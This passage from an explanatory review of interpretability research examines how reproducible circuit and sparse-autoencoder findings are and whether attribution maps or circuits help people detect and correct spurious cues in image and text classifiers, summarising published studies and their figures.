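These counts probably exaggerate the disagreement. Some of the circuits may differ only by a connection that has no effect. The search also didn't test completeness, which might have ruled some of them out. XOR has only four combinations of inputs, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. But larger networks have far more components that could form alternative circuits, and Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale needs to show why.

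One reply is that an explanation need not be unique to be useful. If two circuits both correctly predict that a freight car will lose its label once someone paints over the graffiti, either is good enough for making that prediction. This reply works as long as the user states the purpose. An engineer who wants to delete the neurons that detect graffiti still needs to know which circuit the network uses.

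### New samples and new settings

Real models are too large for an exhaustive search, so researchers instead repeat the tracing and compare the results. The usual measure is the Jaccard index, the number of edges that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either:

$$J(E_1, E_2) = \frac{|E_1 \cap E_2|}{|E_1 \cup E_2|}$$

Two circuits of 100 edges that share 72 have an index of 72 / 128 = 0.56. This is also about the average that Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found for EAP-IG, the gradient method that did best in the *MIB* benchmark. They drew 100 new samples from each set of prompts, with some prompts repeated and others left out, and traced a circuit for each sample. They also tried new prompts and paraphrases, using GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B:

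| What changed | Average overlap | Prompts on which circuit and model disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompts, resampled | 0.56 | 44% |
| New prompts for the same task | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 15% |

Resampling changed the circuits more than new prompts did. One likely reason is that this kind of resampling leaves out about 37% of the prompts each time, which adds a lot of noise. The last row also covers fewer tasks, because the researchers didn't paraphrase the sentences that test subject-verb agreement.

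Some of the variation comes from the model itself. With exact activation patching in GPT-2 Small, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its average effect. With attribution patching, it often exceeded the average, so that method's estimates add considerable noise. Small differences in scores then lead to different circuits when only the top edges are kept.

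Changing the settings can change the circuit even when the prompts stay the same. Méloux and colleagues compared seven configurations of attribution patching and its variants on the instruction-tuned Llama. For prompts that ask for a later year, six of the seven circuits disagreed with the model on about 20% of prompts, so accuracy was no basis for choosing among them. But their overlap with a reference circuit ranged from 0.09 to 1. The circuit with the lowest overlap had 10 edges and shared only three with the reference, which had 28.

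For the sentences about Mary and John, the lowest overlap was 0.07, but all those circuits gave a different answer from the model on at least 69% of prompts. There is little reason to expect two failing circuits to overlap, so the result for years is more worrying. The Jaccard index also counts every edge equally, and the researchers acknowledge that a stable core could exist even if minor edges change. They don't claim to have proved that several circuits are equally correct, since better estimates or more data might remove some of the instability.

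Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, reduced the estimation noise with a small change to EAP-IG. As the input moves from one prompt to the other in $K$ steps, EAP-IG averages the gradients and multiplies the average by the total change in an edge's activation. Their method, CEAP, multiplies each gradient by the change in activation during that step:

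$$\mathrm{score}(a) = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \frac{\partial M(x^k)}{\partial a}\,\big(a^{k+1} - a^k\big)$$

Here $M$ is the output being explained, $x^k$ is the input after $k$ steps, and $a^k$ is the activation at that point. Suppose the activation stays at 0 in the first of two steps, where the gradient is 1, and rises to 2 in the second, where the gradient is 0. EAP-IG gives a score of 2 × 0.5 = 1, although the activation never changed while the output was sensitive to it. CEAP gives 1 × 0 + 0 × 2 = 0.

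Wu and colleagues tested both methods on four models and three tasks, using four separate samples of 1,000 prompts for each. The CEAP circuits overlapped with one another at least as much as the EAP-IG circuits did, and often more.

### A different circuit for each wording

If a model uses two different circuits for the same task, better estimates won't make them match. Wu and colleagues traced a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts that tested subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 Small. The prompts came from several sentence templates, and the circuits fell into two groups according to the template. Circuits in the same group overlapped substantially but shared almost nothing with those in the other group.

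This result is compatible with the overlap of 0.80 for paraphrases because the two experiments measure different things. Méloux and colleagues averaged the edge scores over many prompts before choosing a circuit, whereas Wu and colleagues compared circuits for individual prompts. Averaging over several templates can produce a stable mixture of circuits that the model doesn't use for any one template.

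Two analysts who chose different templates could therefore each find a circuit that is correct for their own prompts, but be mistaken in calling it the circuit for subject-verb agreement. The mistake matters when someone uses the circuit to control the model. In one case, Wu and colleagues used a circuit from one sentence to push the model towards plural verbs in another, but the model favoured singular verbs instead.

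They also examined models trained to have few nonzero weights, hoping these would use the same circuit for every template. Overlap between the templates' circuits did increase as the weights became sparser. But on one of the tasks, overlap between circuits for *different* tasks increased by a similar amount, so the models may have been reusing the same few parts for everything.

### Circuits with a guarantee

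*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) guarantees that a circuit doesn't depend on a few particular examples. The method randomly deletes examples from the dataset, traces a circuit from the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. The final circuit includes components that almost every run selects and excludes those that almost no run selects. If the runs disagree about a component, the method abstains, which also leaves the component out.

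Each photograph has a 60% chance of deletion, and a component needs more than 95% of the votes. Suppose a second analyst's dataset differs in one photograph. In 60% of the runs, that photograph is deleted and the two analysts have identical data. The difference can therefore change a component's share of the votes by at most 40 percentage points, so a share of 95% can't fall below 55%, which is still a majority.

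In general, if $p_{\mathrm{del}}$ is the chance of deletion and $\tau$ is the required share of the votes, the guarantee covers

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p_{\mathrm{del}}} \right\rfloor$$

added, removed or replaced examples. The settings for photographs give 1.17, which rounds down to one. Deleting 90% of the examples would raise $r$ to five, but the tracing method would then have much less data in each run. With larger datasets, Anani and colleagues reached a radius of 59.

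The resulting circuits were smaller. In GPT-2 Small, they needed 38% to 75% fewer edges than EAP-IG's circuits to answer every prompt correctly on three tasks. In ResNet-101, certified circuits for ImageNet classes recognised 95% of the photographs of their class, compared with 83% for ordinary circuits and 78% for the full network.

The accuracy figures for photographs are less impressive than they look, because the researchers tested each circuit only on photographs of its own class. A "crocodile" circuit that labeled every photograph "crocodile" would score 100%. This could explain how a circuit can score higher than the network it came from.

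Anani and colleagues also report that certification removes spurious cues. For the class "digital watch", the method abstained on neurons that respond to hands and wrists. But if the full network uses wrists to recognise watches, leaving those neurons out makes the circuit a worse description of the network. A spurious cue that appears in nearly every photograph of a class, as graffiti might for freight cars, could still get enough votes to stay in the circuit.

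The guarantee covers changes to the dataset but not to the tracing method, so an analyst who scores neurons differently may still find a different circuit. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) instead guarantees that a circuit's output stays close to the full model's for every small change to an input. Anani and colleagues point out that this approach has so far been limited to small models and datasets.

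### Two dictionaries for the same layer

All these comparisons assume that the analysts agree on the nodes. Attention heads and neurons are the same for everyone, but SAE concepts depend on a second round of training. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the same layer of Pythia-160M with the same text in the same order, changing only the random starting weights.

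They paired the concepts of the two SAEs to maximize average similarity. They counted a pair as shared if their encoder directions and their decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the concepts were shared, and only 30% for larger SAEs on Llama 3 8B. With nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the concepts in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight.

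Many of the unshared concepts still had good descriptions, so an analyst could easily build a convincing circuit from concepts that another SAE doesn't contain. The overlap between SAEs fell as they got larger and rose with longer training. It was also higher for SAEs that use a sparsity penalty than for TopK SAEs. Earlier studies found more than 90% agreement between smaller SAEs with a sparsity penalty on GPT-2.

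A circuit's nodes are probably more stable than the average concept, so fewer than 70% of them would likely change with another SAE. A circuit contains the concepts with the most influence, and *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that the stable concepts carry most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict the output. The unstable ones have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare surface details of the text.

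Gerasimov and colleagues also found that different SAEs can recover the same small subspace but divide it differently. One SAE might represent a three-dimensional space with the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Another might use (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3) and (2/3, −1/3, 2/3). Both sets span the same space, but no direction in one has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any direction in the other, so the SAEs share no concepts in this space by Paulo and Belrose's standard. Comparing groups of concepts instead of single concepts would reveal the agreement.

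For circuits, whether two concepts have the same effect matters more than whether they point in the same direction. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) therefore tests whether ablating each concept in a matched pair changes the output in the same way. In the vision transformer DINOv2, the share of pairs that pass this test rises from layer 6 to layer 11.

### Concepts from an untrained network

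Agreement between SAEs would not prove that their concepts come from anything the model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, used the same idea as the scrambling test for attribution maps. They replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers, trained SAEs on the randomized models, and had a language model describe 100 concepts from each SAE. The language model then judged, from each description alone, whether the words marked in a text matched it.

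In the larger models, the descriptions for random networks scored about as well as those for trained ones. In a control where each word received a new random vector every time it appeared, the scores were close to chance. The score therefore reflects some structure, but not necessarily structure learned in training.

A random network can preserve patterns that are already in the text. If the word "graffiti" always enters the network as the same vector, some direction in a later layer will probably respond to it, and "the word graffiti" will describe that direction accurately. Heap and colleagues found that concepts from random networks tended to respond to one or a few words. In trained networks, concepts became less tied to particular words in later layers, but the description scores did not reflect this difference.

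Heap and colleagues say they are not claiming that SAEs learn nothing from trained models, and they cite contrary results. Bricken and colleagues found that description scores did separate trained from random one-layer models, and Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from a trained chess model than from a random one. Heap and colleagues also saw a larger gap between trained and random models among the smallest models they tested.

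Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model intact and randomized parts of the SAE. In one version, each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. On Gemma-2-2B, these restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for targeted edits to the model, while ordinary SAEs scored 0.90 and 0.72.

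The restriction still lets directions change considerably. A direction of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a newly learned component of length 0.6, and the encoder was trained without this restriction. Korznikov and colleagues' results on artificial data are harder to dismiss because the researchers knew the true concepts. When some concepts were much more common than others, four types of SAE explained 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true concepts, almost all of them common ones, and TopK recovered 43%. A rare concept that causes an occasional error could therefore be missing from an SAE that looks accurate.

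### Which concepts belong together?

Even with the same graph in front of them, two people can draw different diagrams. Suppose four concepts have these edges into the "freight car" concept:

| Concept | Edge weight |
|---|---|
| Spray-painted letters | +3 |
| Company lettering | −1 |
| Bright paint | −2 |
| Steel panels | +4 |

One analyst groups the two kinds of lettering as "text", with a combined weight of +2, and the other two concepts as "surface", also +2. A colleague groups the spray-painted letters with the bright paint as "graffiti", at +1, and the rest as "wagon", at +3. Both diagrams add up to 4. If both analysts leave out groups with a weight below 2, neither diagram shows "graffiti", because the colleague drops that group and the first analyst never made one.

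Analysts make similar choices when they name groups and select paths. Labeling a group "say a capital" already suggests what the circuit does. When a graph has hundreds of nodes, the final diagram usually shows only the paths that made sense to the analyst.

Programs can now do some of this work, as GPT-5 mini did for prompts like the one about Dallas. Probe prompting groups concepts by how they respond to additional prompts. In both cases, interventions gave good evidence that the groups affect the model as expected on simple factual prompts. This is little evidence about how well the groupings work in graphs where nobody knows the intermediate step beforehand. Automation also makes the choices easier to repeat, but everyone who runs the same program will repeat its mistakes.

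### Committing to a prediction

Analysts can check much of this before they publish a circuit. Méloux and colleagues recommend resampling the inputs at least 100 times and reporting the average overlap. They tentatively suggest a minimum of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable; their own average for EAP-IG was 0.56. They also recommend varying the settings and disclosing any result that appears under only one setting. Heap and colleagues recommend routine comparisons with randomised models. Analysts can also test the circuit on new inputs, as long as these include wordings they didn't use to find it.

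None of this prevents an analyst from explaining any result of an intervention after the fact. In the 36 + 59 experiment, the reasoning that seemed to explain one of the model's wrong answers did not explain the other. Writing down both predictions before the experiment would have made the failure as easy to see as the success.

*What's the plan?* (2026) makes such predictions specific by turning Lindsey and colleagues' finding that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans rhymes into two requirements that other researchers can test. Information about the rhyme must appear by the end of the first line, and it must then influence the words that lead up to the rhyme. The study measured both with 1,050 lines from ten rhyme families. It found evidence of planning across 23 open models, with circuits that resembled those in Haiku.

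*Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes information that is present in a model from information that the model uses. If a couplet's first line ends in "fright", a classifier might be able to predict the later rhyme "night" from the activations at the line break, but that would show only that the information is present. To test whether the model uses it, researchers replace those activations with ones from a couplet with a different rhyme. If the model does use it, the ending should change to match the new rhyme. An analyst who tests a circuit this way should decide beforehand how many endings have to change, and at which layer.

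## Which explanation helps people find and correct a wrong reason?

An explanation is useful against a wrong reason only if someone can act on it. For example, a person has to notice that a freight car classifier depends on graffiti, and then change the model so that it no longer does. Researchers have mostly used attribution maps to study how people notice wrong reasons and circuits to study how to correct them, so the two kinds of explanation are hard to compare.

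### Judging a prediction from a map

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports 19 online studies with 50 people each. On average, participants rated their knowledge of machine learning between having heard of it and knowing the basics. In one task, they looked at a photograph of a bird with a Grad-CAM map for the model's prediction and judged whether the prediction was correct. The researchers hid the species names so participants had to rely on the map. Participants accepted 72.4% of the correct predictions, but also 67.2% of the wrong ones. With ImageNet photographs, the figures were 70.8% and 55.2%.

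In a harder task, participants saw four maps of the same photograph, each for a different class. They had to pick the map for the correct class and the map for the class the model had chosen. A random guess would be right 25% of the time for each pick.

| Task | Birds, model right | Birds, model wrong | ImageNet, model right | ImageNet, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the correct class | 71.2% | 26.4% | 51.2% | 30.0% |
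| Pick the model's choice | 69.2% | 53.6% | 48.0% | 35.6% |

When the model misidentified a bird, participants were barely better than chance at picking the correct class. The maps therefore helped least with the model's mistakes, where people most needed help, although bird experts might have done better.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE has people rate vague qualities on fine scales, which makes their answers unreliable. This objection mainly concerns explanations that compare parts of a photograph with stored examples, and has less force against a simple choice between four maps. A bigger limitation for our question is that HIVE didn't test whether people can detect a wrong reason behind a right answer. For example, a classifier that recognises freight cars by their graffiti usually gives the right answer.

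Participants valued the explanations anyway. They would prefer a model without explanations only if it were at least 6.2% more accurate for a low-risk use such as identifying birds, or 10.9% more accurate for a high-risk use such as driving.

### Learning the model's rule

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested whether maps teach people the rule a model follows. They recruited 1,150 people online and analysed the answers of 723. In each of three rounds, participants studied five photographs with the model's predictions and maps, then predicted the model's answers for seven new photographs without maps. One comparison group saw no maps, and another saw heatmaps of visually striking regions, computed without using the model.

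There were three tasks. In the first, the model distinguished wolves from huskies by the background, such as snow or grass. In the second, it distinguished two families of leaves that people can't easily tell apart by shape. In the third, it often confused kit foxes with red foxes. These are the average accuracies of people's predictions over the three rounds:

| Explanation | Wolf or husky | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
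|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Heatmap unrelated to the model | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Gradient | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |
| Integrated Gradients | 71.1% | 83.4% | 58.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |

SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of several noisy copies of a photograph. It was the only method that gave a statistically significant benefit in both the wolf and leaf tasks, and no method helped in the fox task.

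Colin and colleagues think this is because maps show where to look but not what to look for. A map that highlights snow makes the rule easy to guess, but one that highlights a fox's ears doesn't show whether their width or their pointed tips mattered. The researchers tested this idea by measuring how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked, and found that the maps helped less when the regions were more similar.

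This fits the example of graffiti on a freight car. But the evidence comes from only three tasks, which also differ in other ways. The model's mistakes on foxes may not follow any rule that people could learn from 15 photographs. Colin and colleagues didn't test whether a list of concepts or a circuit would have helped where the maps failed.

Their results also cast doubt on using deletion scores to choose a map for people. Some of the least useful methods in the wolf and leaf tasks had some of the best deletion scores. In the HIVE studies, Kim and colleagues likewise found almost no correlation between how well a map located the object and how confident people were in the prediction.

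### Cues that nobody mentioned

Before deployment, a developer usually doesn't know which wrong reason to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, recreated this situation by adding a cue (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. They counted a model as faulty if adding the cue to other images switched its answer to that class more than 85% of the time. A model counted as normal if this rate was below 10% for every class and cue.

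They then asked 200 people whether they would recommend deploying a dog breed classifier. About half of them had trained a machine learning model. The participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, the training images that had most influenced a prediction, or only the predictions. The researchers told one group about possible spurious cues but not the other.

None of the explanations helped the uninformed group detect the fault. In the informed group, which had been warned about spurious cues, only TCAV helped, and only when the cues were visible. The warning wasn't enough to make the SmoothGrad attribution maps useful.

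The computer experiments in the same paper suggest one reason. On images without the cue, the maps of faulty models were too similar to those of normal models to reveal the fault. A map can highlight only what is in the photograph, so no map of a clean wagon can show that graffiti would have changed the answer. Adebayo and colleagues therefore advise users to compute maps for images that contain the suspected cue, and for the class it makes more likely, but users can do this only if they have already guessed the fault.

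Some attribution maps also raised false alarms, highlighting a planted cue even when the model didn't depend on it. Adebayo and colleagues used SSIM to compare maps, the similarity measure that Binder and colleagues criticised for favouring noisy maps, so the exact scores call for some caution. The study of people doesn't depend on SSIM.

In the wolf task, by contrast, maps helped people who hadn't been told about the background. One likely explanation is that every photograph of a wolf or husky has a background, so participants repeatedly saw the model use the cue. A hospital tag or a bird feeder may appear in only a few of the images that a developer inspects.

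*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic and suggests that some post-hoc explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations. It proposes a score for comparing all types of explanation when the cue is unknown. The score can show that an explanation contains information about a fault, but a person may still fail to notice it.

Circuits can still miss a cue that is absent from the image. An instance circuit for a clean wagon normally leaves out the inactive graffiti concept, although a global circuit could include it.

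### Students reading circuits

Much less is known about how people use circuits. Participants in the studies of vision transformers and Granular Concept Circuits judged whether concepts or connections made sense, but didn't use them to find a fault.

In *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, Eidt and Feldhus (2026) came closer to a comparison by giving the same 18 computer science undergraduates both kinds of explanation. ELIA is a web application that analyses OLMo-2, an open 7-billion-parameter language model. It has one page for attribution maps, one for circuits traced with a cross-layer transcoder, and one that compares a prompt's activations with the typical activations for different kinds of task. A second model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, describes the results in words.

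The students rated the circuit page and the page about tasks significantly higher than the attribution page. The heatmap got the lowest score for ease of use, with a median of 3 out of 5. But in interviews, students said the main circuit graph overwhelmed them. They preferred a tool that let them explore a small part of it at a time.

They also answered three multiple-choice questions about each page. Novices got 95% right on average, students with intermediate experience 98% and the most experienced students 100%. Eidt and Feldhus conclude that the system lowered the barrier for beginners, because the correlation between experience and score was not significant. But with 18 people and scores this close to the maximum, the study could easily have missed a real difference. The students also had written explanations and a facilitator, so their scores don't show how well they could read the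 graphs without help.

The quality of the written explanations may have affected the comparison too. An automatic check confirmed 181 of 204 claims about the attribution maps (89%) and 297 of 308 claims about the circuits (96%). For some claims, the check relied on the same model that wrote them.

The study therefore shows that students can answer questions about a circuit when they have help. Nobody asked them to look for a wrong reason, so the study didn't test whether a circuit helps them find one.

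### Removing gender from a profession classifier

The best-documented case of using a circuit to correct a wrong reason comes from Marks and colleagues. They trained a classifier on biographies of male professors and female nurses. Gender predicted profession perfectly in these data, so nothing in them indicated that the classifier should use profession rather than gender.

Their method, SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming), has four steps:

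1. Trace the circuit of SAE concepts behind the classifier's answers.
2. Inspect each concept and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Ablate the irrelevant concepts.
4. If necessary, train the classifier again on the same biographies with those concepts still ablated.

The circuit had 67 concepts. Marks and colleagues looked at text that activated each one and at the words it promoted, and judged 55 to be irrelevant. Some of these promoted words associated with women in women's biographies. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses:

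| Classifier | Accuracy for profession | Agreement with gender | Accuracy for the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Best 55 neurons removed | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Best 55 concepts removed | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

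Agreement with gender should be about 50%, because half the people in each profession are male in the test data. The concept bottleneck is an alternative method in which the classifier's only input is how closely a text matches a set of concepts. For the two rows marked "best", the researchers found the neurons or concepts that contributed most to predicting gender by using the balanced data, which an ordinary user of SHIFT would not have.

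SHIFT almost eliminated the classifier's dependence on gender, and after retraining, it was nearly as good as a classifier trained on balanced data. Choosing concepts by human judgement worked at least as well as choosing them automatically. Marks and colleagues gave up on applying SHIFT to neurons because they found almost none of them interpretable.

Marks and colleagues write that SHIFT can work even when nobody knows the unintended cue in advance. Their experiment doesn't fully test this, because the people who judged the concepts had also designed the dataset and knew that gender was the problem. Someone without that knowledge might have kept some of the 55 concepts they removed, or removed useful ones. The experiment also used Pythia-70M, a very small model. Judging 67 concepts by hand is practical, but graphs for larger models often contain hundreds.

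The comparison doesn't include an attribution map. A map of the biographies might well have highlighted "she" and "her", and a developer could then have deleted these words from the training data. Less obvious cues, such as descriptions more common in women's biographies, might have been harder to remove this way. The result therefore shows that a circuit can support a good correction, but not that the circuit was necessary.

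### One concept per class

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* applies a similar idea to seven ImageNet classes, including "freight car". For each class, the researchers used one photograph with a spurious cue and traced a circuit with three concepts per layer. They found the cue in all seven circuits and ablated that concept.

The test measures whether the model gives a class a higher score when the object is present than when only the cue is. If $x_{\text{object}}$ is a random photograph of a freight car and $x_{\text{cue}}$ a random photograph of graffiti without one, the measure (called AUC) is

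$$\mathrm{AUC} = P\big(f(x_{\text{object}}) > f(x_{\text{cue}})\big)$$

where $f$ is the model's score for "freight car". An AUC of 1 means that the photograph of the object always wins, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Model | Accuracy on ImageNet | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.849 | 0.854 |
| One concept ablated per class | 0.848 | 0.904 |
| SpuFix | 0.848 | 0.917 |

The correction cut the share of pairs that the model ranked the wrong way round by about a third, from about 14.6% to 9.6%, and accuracy hardly changed. The correction worked across a whole class, even though it came from a circuit from one photograph.

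But SpuFix, a method by Neuhaus and colleagues, did slightly better without a circuit. It finds and reduces spurious cues by analysing all the training photographs of a class. The circuit needs far fewer photographs, provided that someone can pick one that contains the cue.

The researchers could do that because Neuhaus and colleagues had already identified the cues in these classes. The experiment resembles the condition in which Adebayo and colleagues told people what to look for. It doesn't show how often someone would find a new cue in a circuit or wrongly remove a concept the model needs.

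### Finding cues automatically

Chen and colleagues tried to find spurious cues without knowing them beforehand. For each class, they searched the global circuit of a vision transformer for concepts that have a high edge weight but are rarely active in photographs of that class. They found graffiti for "freight car" and bird feeders for "hummingbird", the same cues Neuhaus and colleagues had found.

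Interference looks much like a spurious reason. Suppose graffiti and a "freight car" concept have a virtual weight of 2 and are active together in 10% of cases, so the edge weight is 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. A wheel concept with a virtual weight of 0.4 and a rate of 50% gets the same edge weight. The search would mark graffiti as spurious because its rate is lower. But Chen and colleagues multiply by the rate because they regard a pair with a large virtual weight and a low rate as likely interference.

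Multiplication makes such pairs less prominent but doesn't show which of them matter. An intervention can test this by activating the graffiti concept in photographs without a freight car. If the "freight car" score rises, the connection is a real fault, and if it doesn't change, the connection is probably interference. For graffiti, the residual replacement study provides independent evidence, because ablating the concept improved the AUC.

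The search could also miss the most common spurious cues. Chen and colleagues assume that a spurious cue rarely appears with the class in an unbiased set of photographs, and they combined three datasets to get closer to such a set. But most duck photographs probably show water in any dataset. Chen and colleagues would then classify a water concept with a high edge weight as "causal", their term for concepts that the model depends on and that often appear with the class.

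Two rediscovered cues are a promising start, but we can't tell from them how many of the concepts on such a list are false alarms. A person still has to name the concepts, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

### Waterbirds on land

Chen and colleagues also used circuits to correct a bird classifier. The Waterbirds dataset mostly shows landbirds on land and waterbirds on water, so a classifier can learn to identify the birds by the background. The researchers traced one circuit for training photographs with land backgrounds and another for those with water backgrounds. They assumed that concepts found in both circuits describe birds, and ablated those found in only one.

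For example, if the land circuit contained "beak", "wing" and "forest" and the water circuit contained "beak", "wing" and "waves", they would remove "forest" and "waves". These are the accuracies for CLIP with different corrections:

| Correction | Landbirds on land | Waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| Random active concepts removed | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| SAE | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 0.97 | 0.56 |
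| SpLiCE | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.95 | 0.71 |

SpLiCE describes the model's final layer in terms of named concepts, and a person removed concepts such as "bamboo" and "forest" from that description. The circuit method did 11 percentage points better than SpLiCE on photographs of waterbirds against land backgrounds, and it didn't need a person to choose the concepts. But somebody had to sort the photographs by background first, so the method corrected a fault that was already known.

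The table compares circuits only with other concept-based methods, so we can't tell from the 11 points whether circuits are better than attribution maps.

The two columns also don't show whether the correction made the classifier ignore the background or answer "waterbird" more often. Either would raise the accuracy for waterbirds on land, and the drop from 0.98 to 0.95 for landbirds fits the second possibility. Such a shift can easily happen. The random ablation caused one in the opposite direction, towards "landbird", with perfect accuracy for landbirds and only 0.22 for waterbirds.

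Results for landbirds on water would help settle this. A classifier that ignores the background should get better at recognising them, while one that simply favours "waterbird" should get worse. Chen and colleagues followed the evaluation used for SpLiCE, which covers only birds on land.

The rule for choosing concepts may also remove too much. Since most birds on water in the training photographs are waterbirds, a concept such as "webbed feet" might appear only in the water circuit. The method would then ablate that concept as if it were part of the background.

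### Misleading text in images

CLIP can mistake an object for whatever a piece of text in the picture says it is. Żukowska and colleagues used their Vi-CD circuits to defend an open version of CLIP against this kind of attack. For 13 words that often fooled the model, they compared the same images with and without the text and traced the circuit responsible for the difference. At each component in the circuit, they calculated the average direction $v$ in which the text moved the activations. They then subtracted that direction from new activations:

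$$h' = h - \alpha\,\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{\langle h, v\rangle}{\lVert v\rVert^2}\right)v$$

Here $h$ is the activation at one patch and $\alpha$ is the strength of the correction. If $v$ is (1, 0), $h$ is (3, 4) and $\alpha$ is 1, the result is (0, 4). An activation of (−3, 4) does not change because it points away from the text direction.

The table shows results at settings chosen to reduce the attack's success by about 90%. "Border text" is text on a frame around the image.

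| Measure | Large text | Small text | Border text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 39.1% → 2.8% | 39.4% → 1.6% | 39.5% → 3.1% |
| Accuracy on attacked images | 34.7% → 50.0% | 34.7% → 49.1% | 34.4% → 45.0% |
| Accuracy on clean images | 57.0% → 55.8% | 57.1% → 55.7% | 57.1% → 49.9% |

The researchers selected for a large reduction in successful attacks, so the loss of accuracy is the more informative result. It is small for text inside the image but considerable for border text. Random circuits of the same size didn't have the same effect, which is good evidence that Vi-CD found relevant places to intervene.

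In a second test, someone had added words about danger to image captions to manipulate a search system. When Żukowska and colleagues weakened circuits for three kinds of weapon, the manipulation's success rate fell from 11.7% to about 5%. Ordinary searches worked about as well as before or slightly better.

No one had to understand the circuit to make these corrections. Its nodes have no names, and the researchers knew about the attack from the start. A map might well have been enough to discover the problem, because the text occupies its own part of the image, which a heatmap can highlight. A user could then cover the text in that image. The circuit let the researchers change the model once for many images, which a map alone doesn't allow.

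### A fair comparison

None of these studies gave one group of people maps and another group circuits, and asked both to find the same hidden fault. ELIA comes closest, but it measured ratings and comprehension. In the other studies, many of the people who used maps had little experience, and some had to detect cues that nobody had mentioned. The people who corrected models with circuits were usually the method's developers, and they knew the cue beforehand. These differences alone could explain the better results for circuits.

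Developers can also use one tool to find a fault and another to correct it. A developer who learns from an attribution map that a model relies on graffiti can collect more photographs of clean wagons, and SpuFix corrects a model without tracing a circuit. Adebayo and colleagues also cite a method by Plumb et al. that identifies spurious patterns and counters them by changing the training data.

The planted cues of Adebayo and colleagues would suit a direct trial well. Researchers could randomly assign experienced developers to receive maps, circuits, both or only the model's predictions. Only some models would have a planted cue, so the trial would also measure false alarms. The developers would have a fixed time to name the cue and correct the model. Researchers would then test the corrected model on every combination of object and cue, including the groups missing from the Waterbirds results.

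The choice of cue would matter. If the results of Colin and colleagues hold more generally, maps should do well when the cue is in a different part of the picture from the object, like snow behind a wolf. Circuits should have their greatest advantage when the cue and the object share the same pixels, like graffiti on a freight car.
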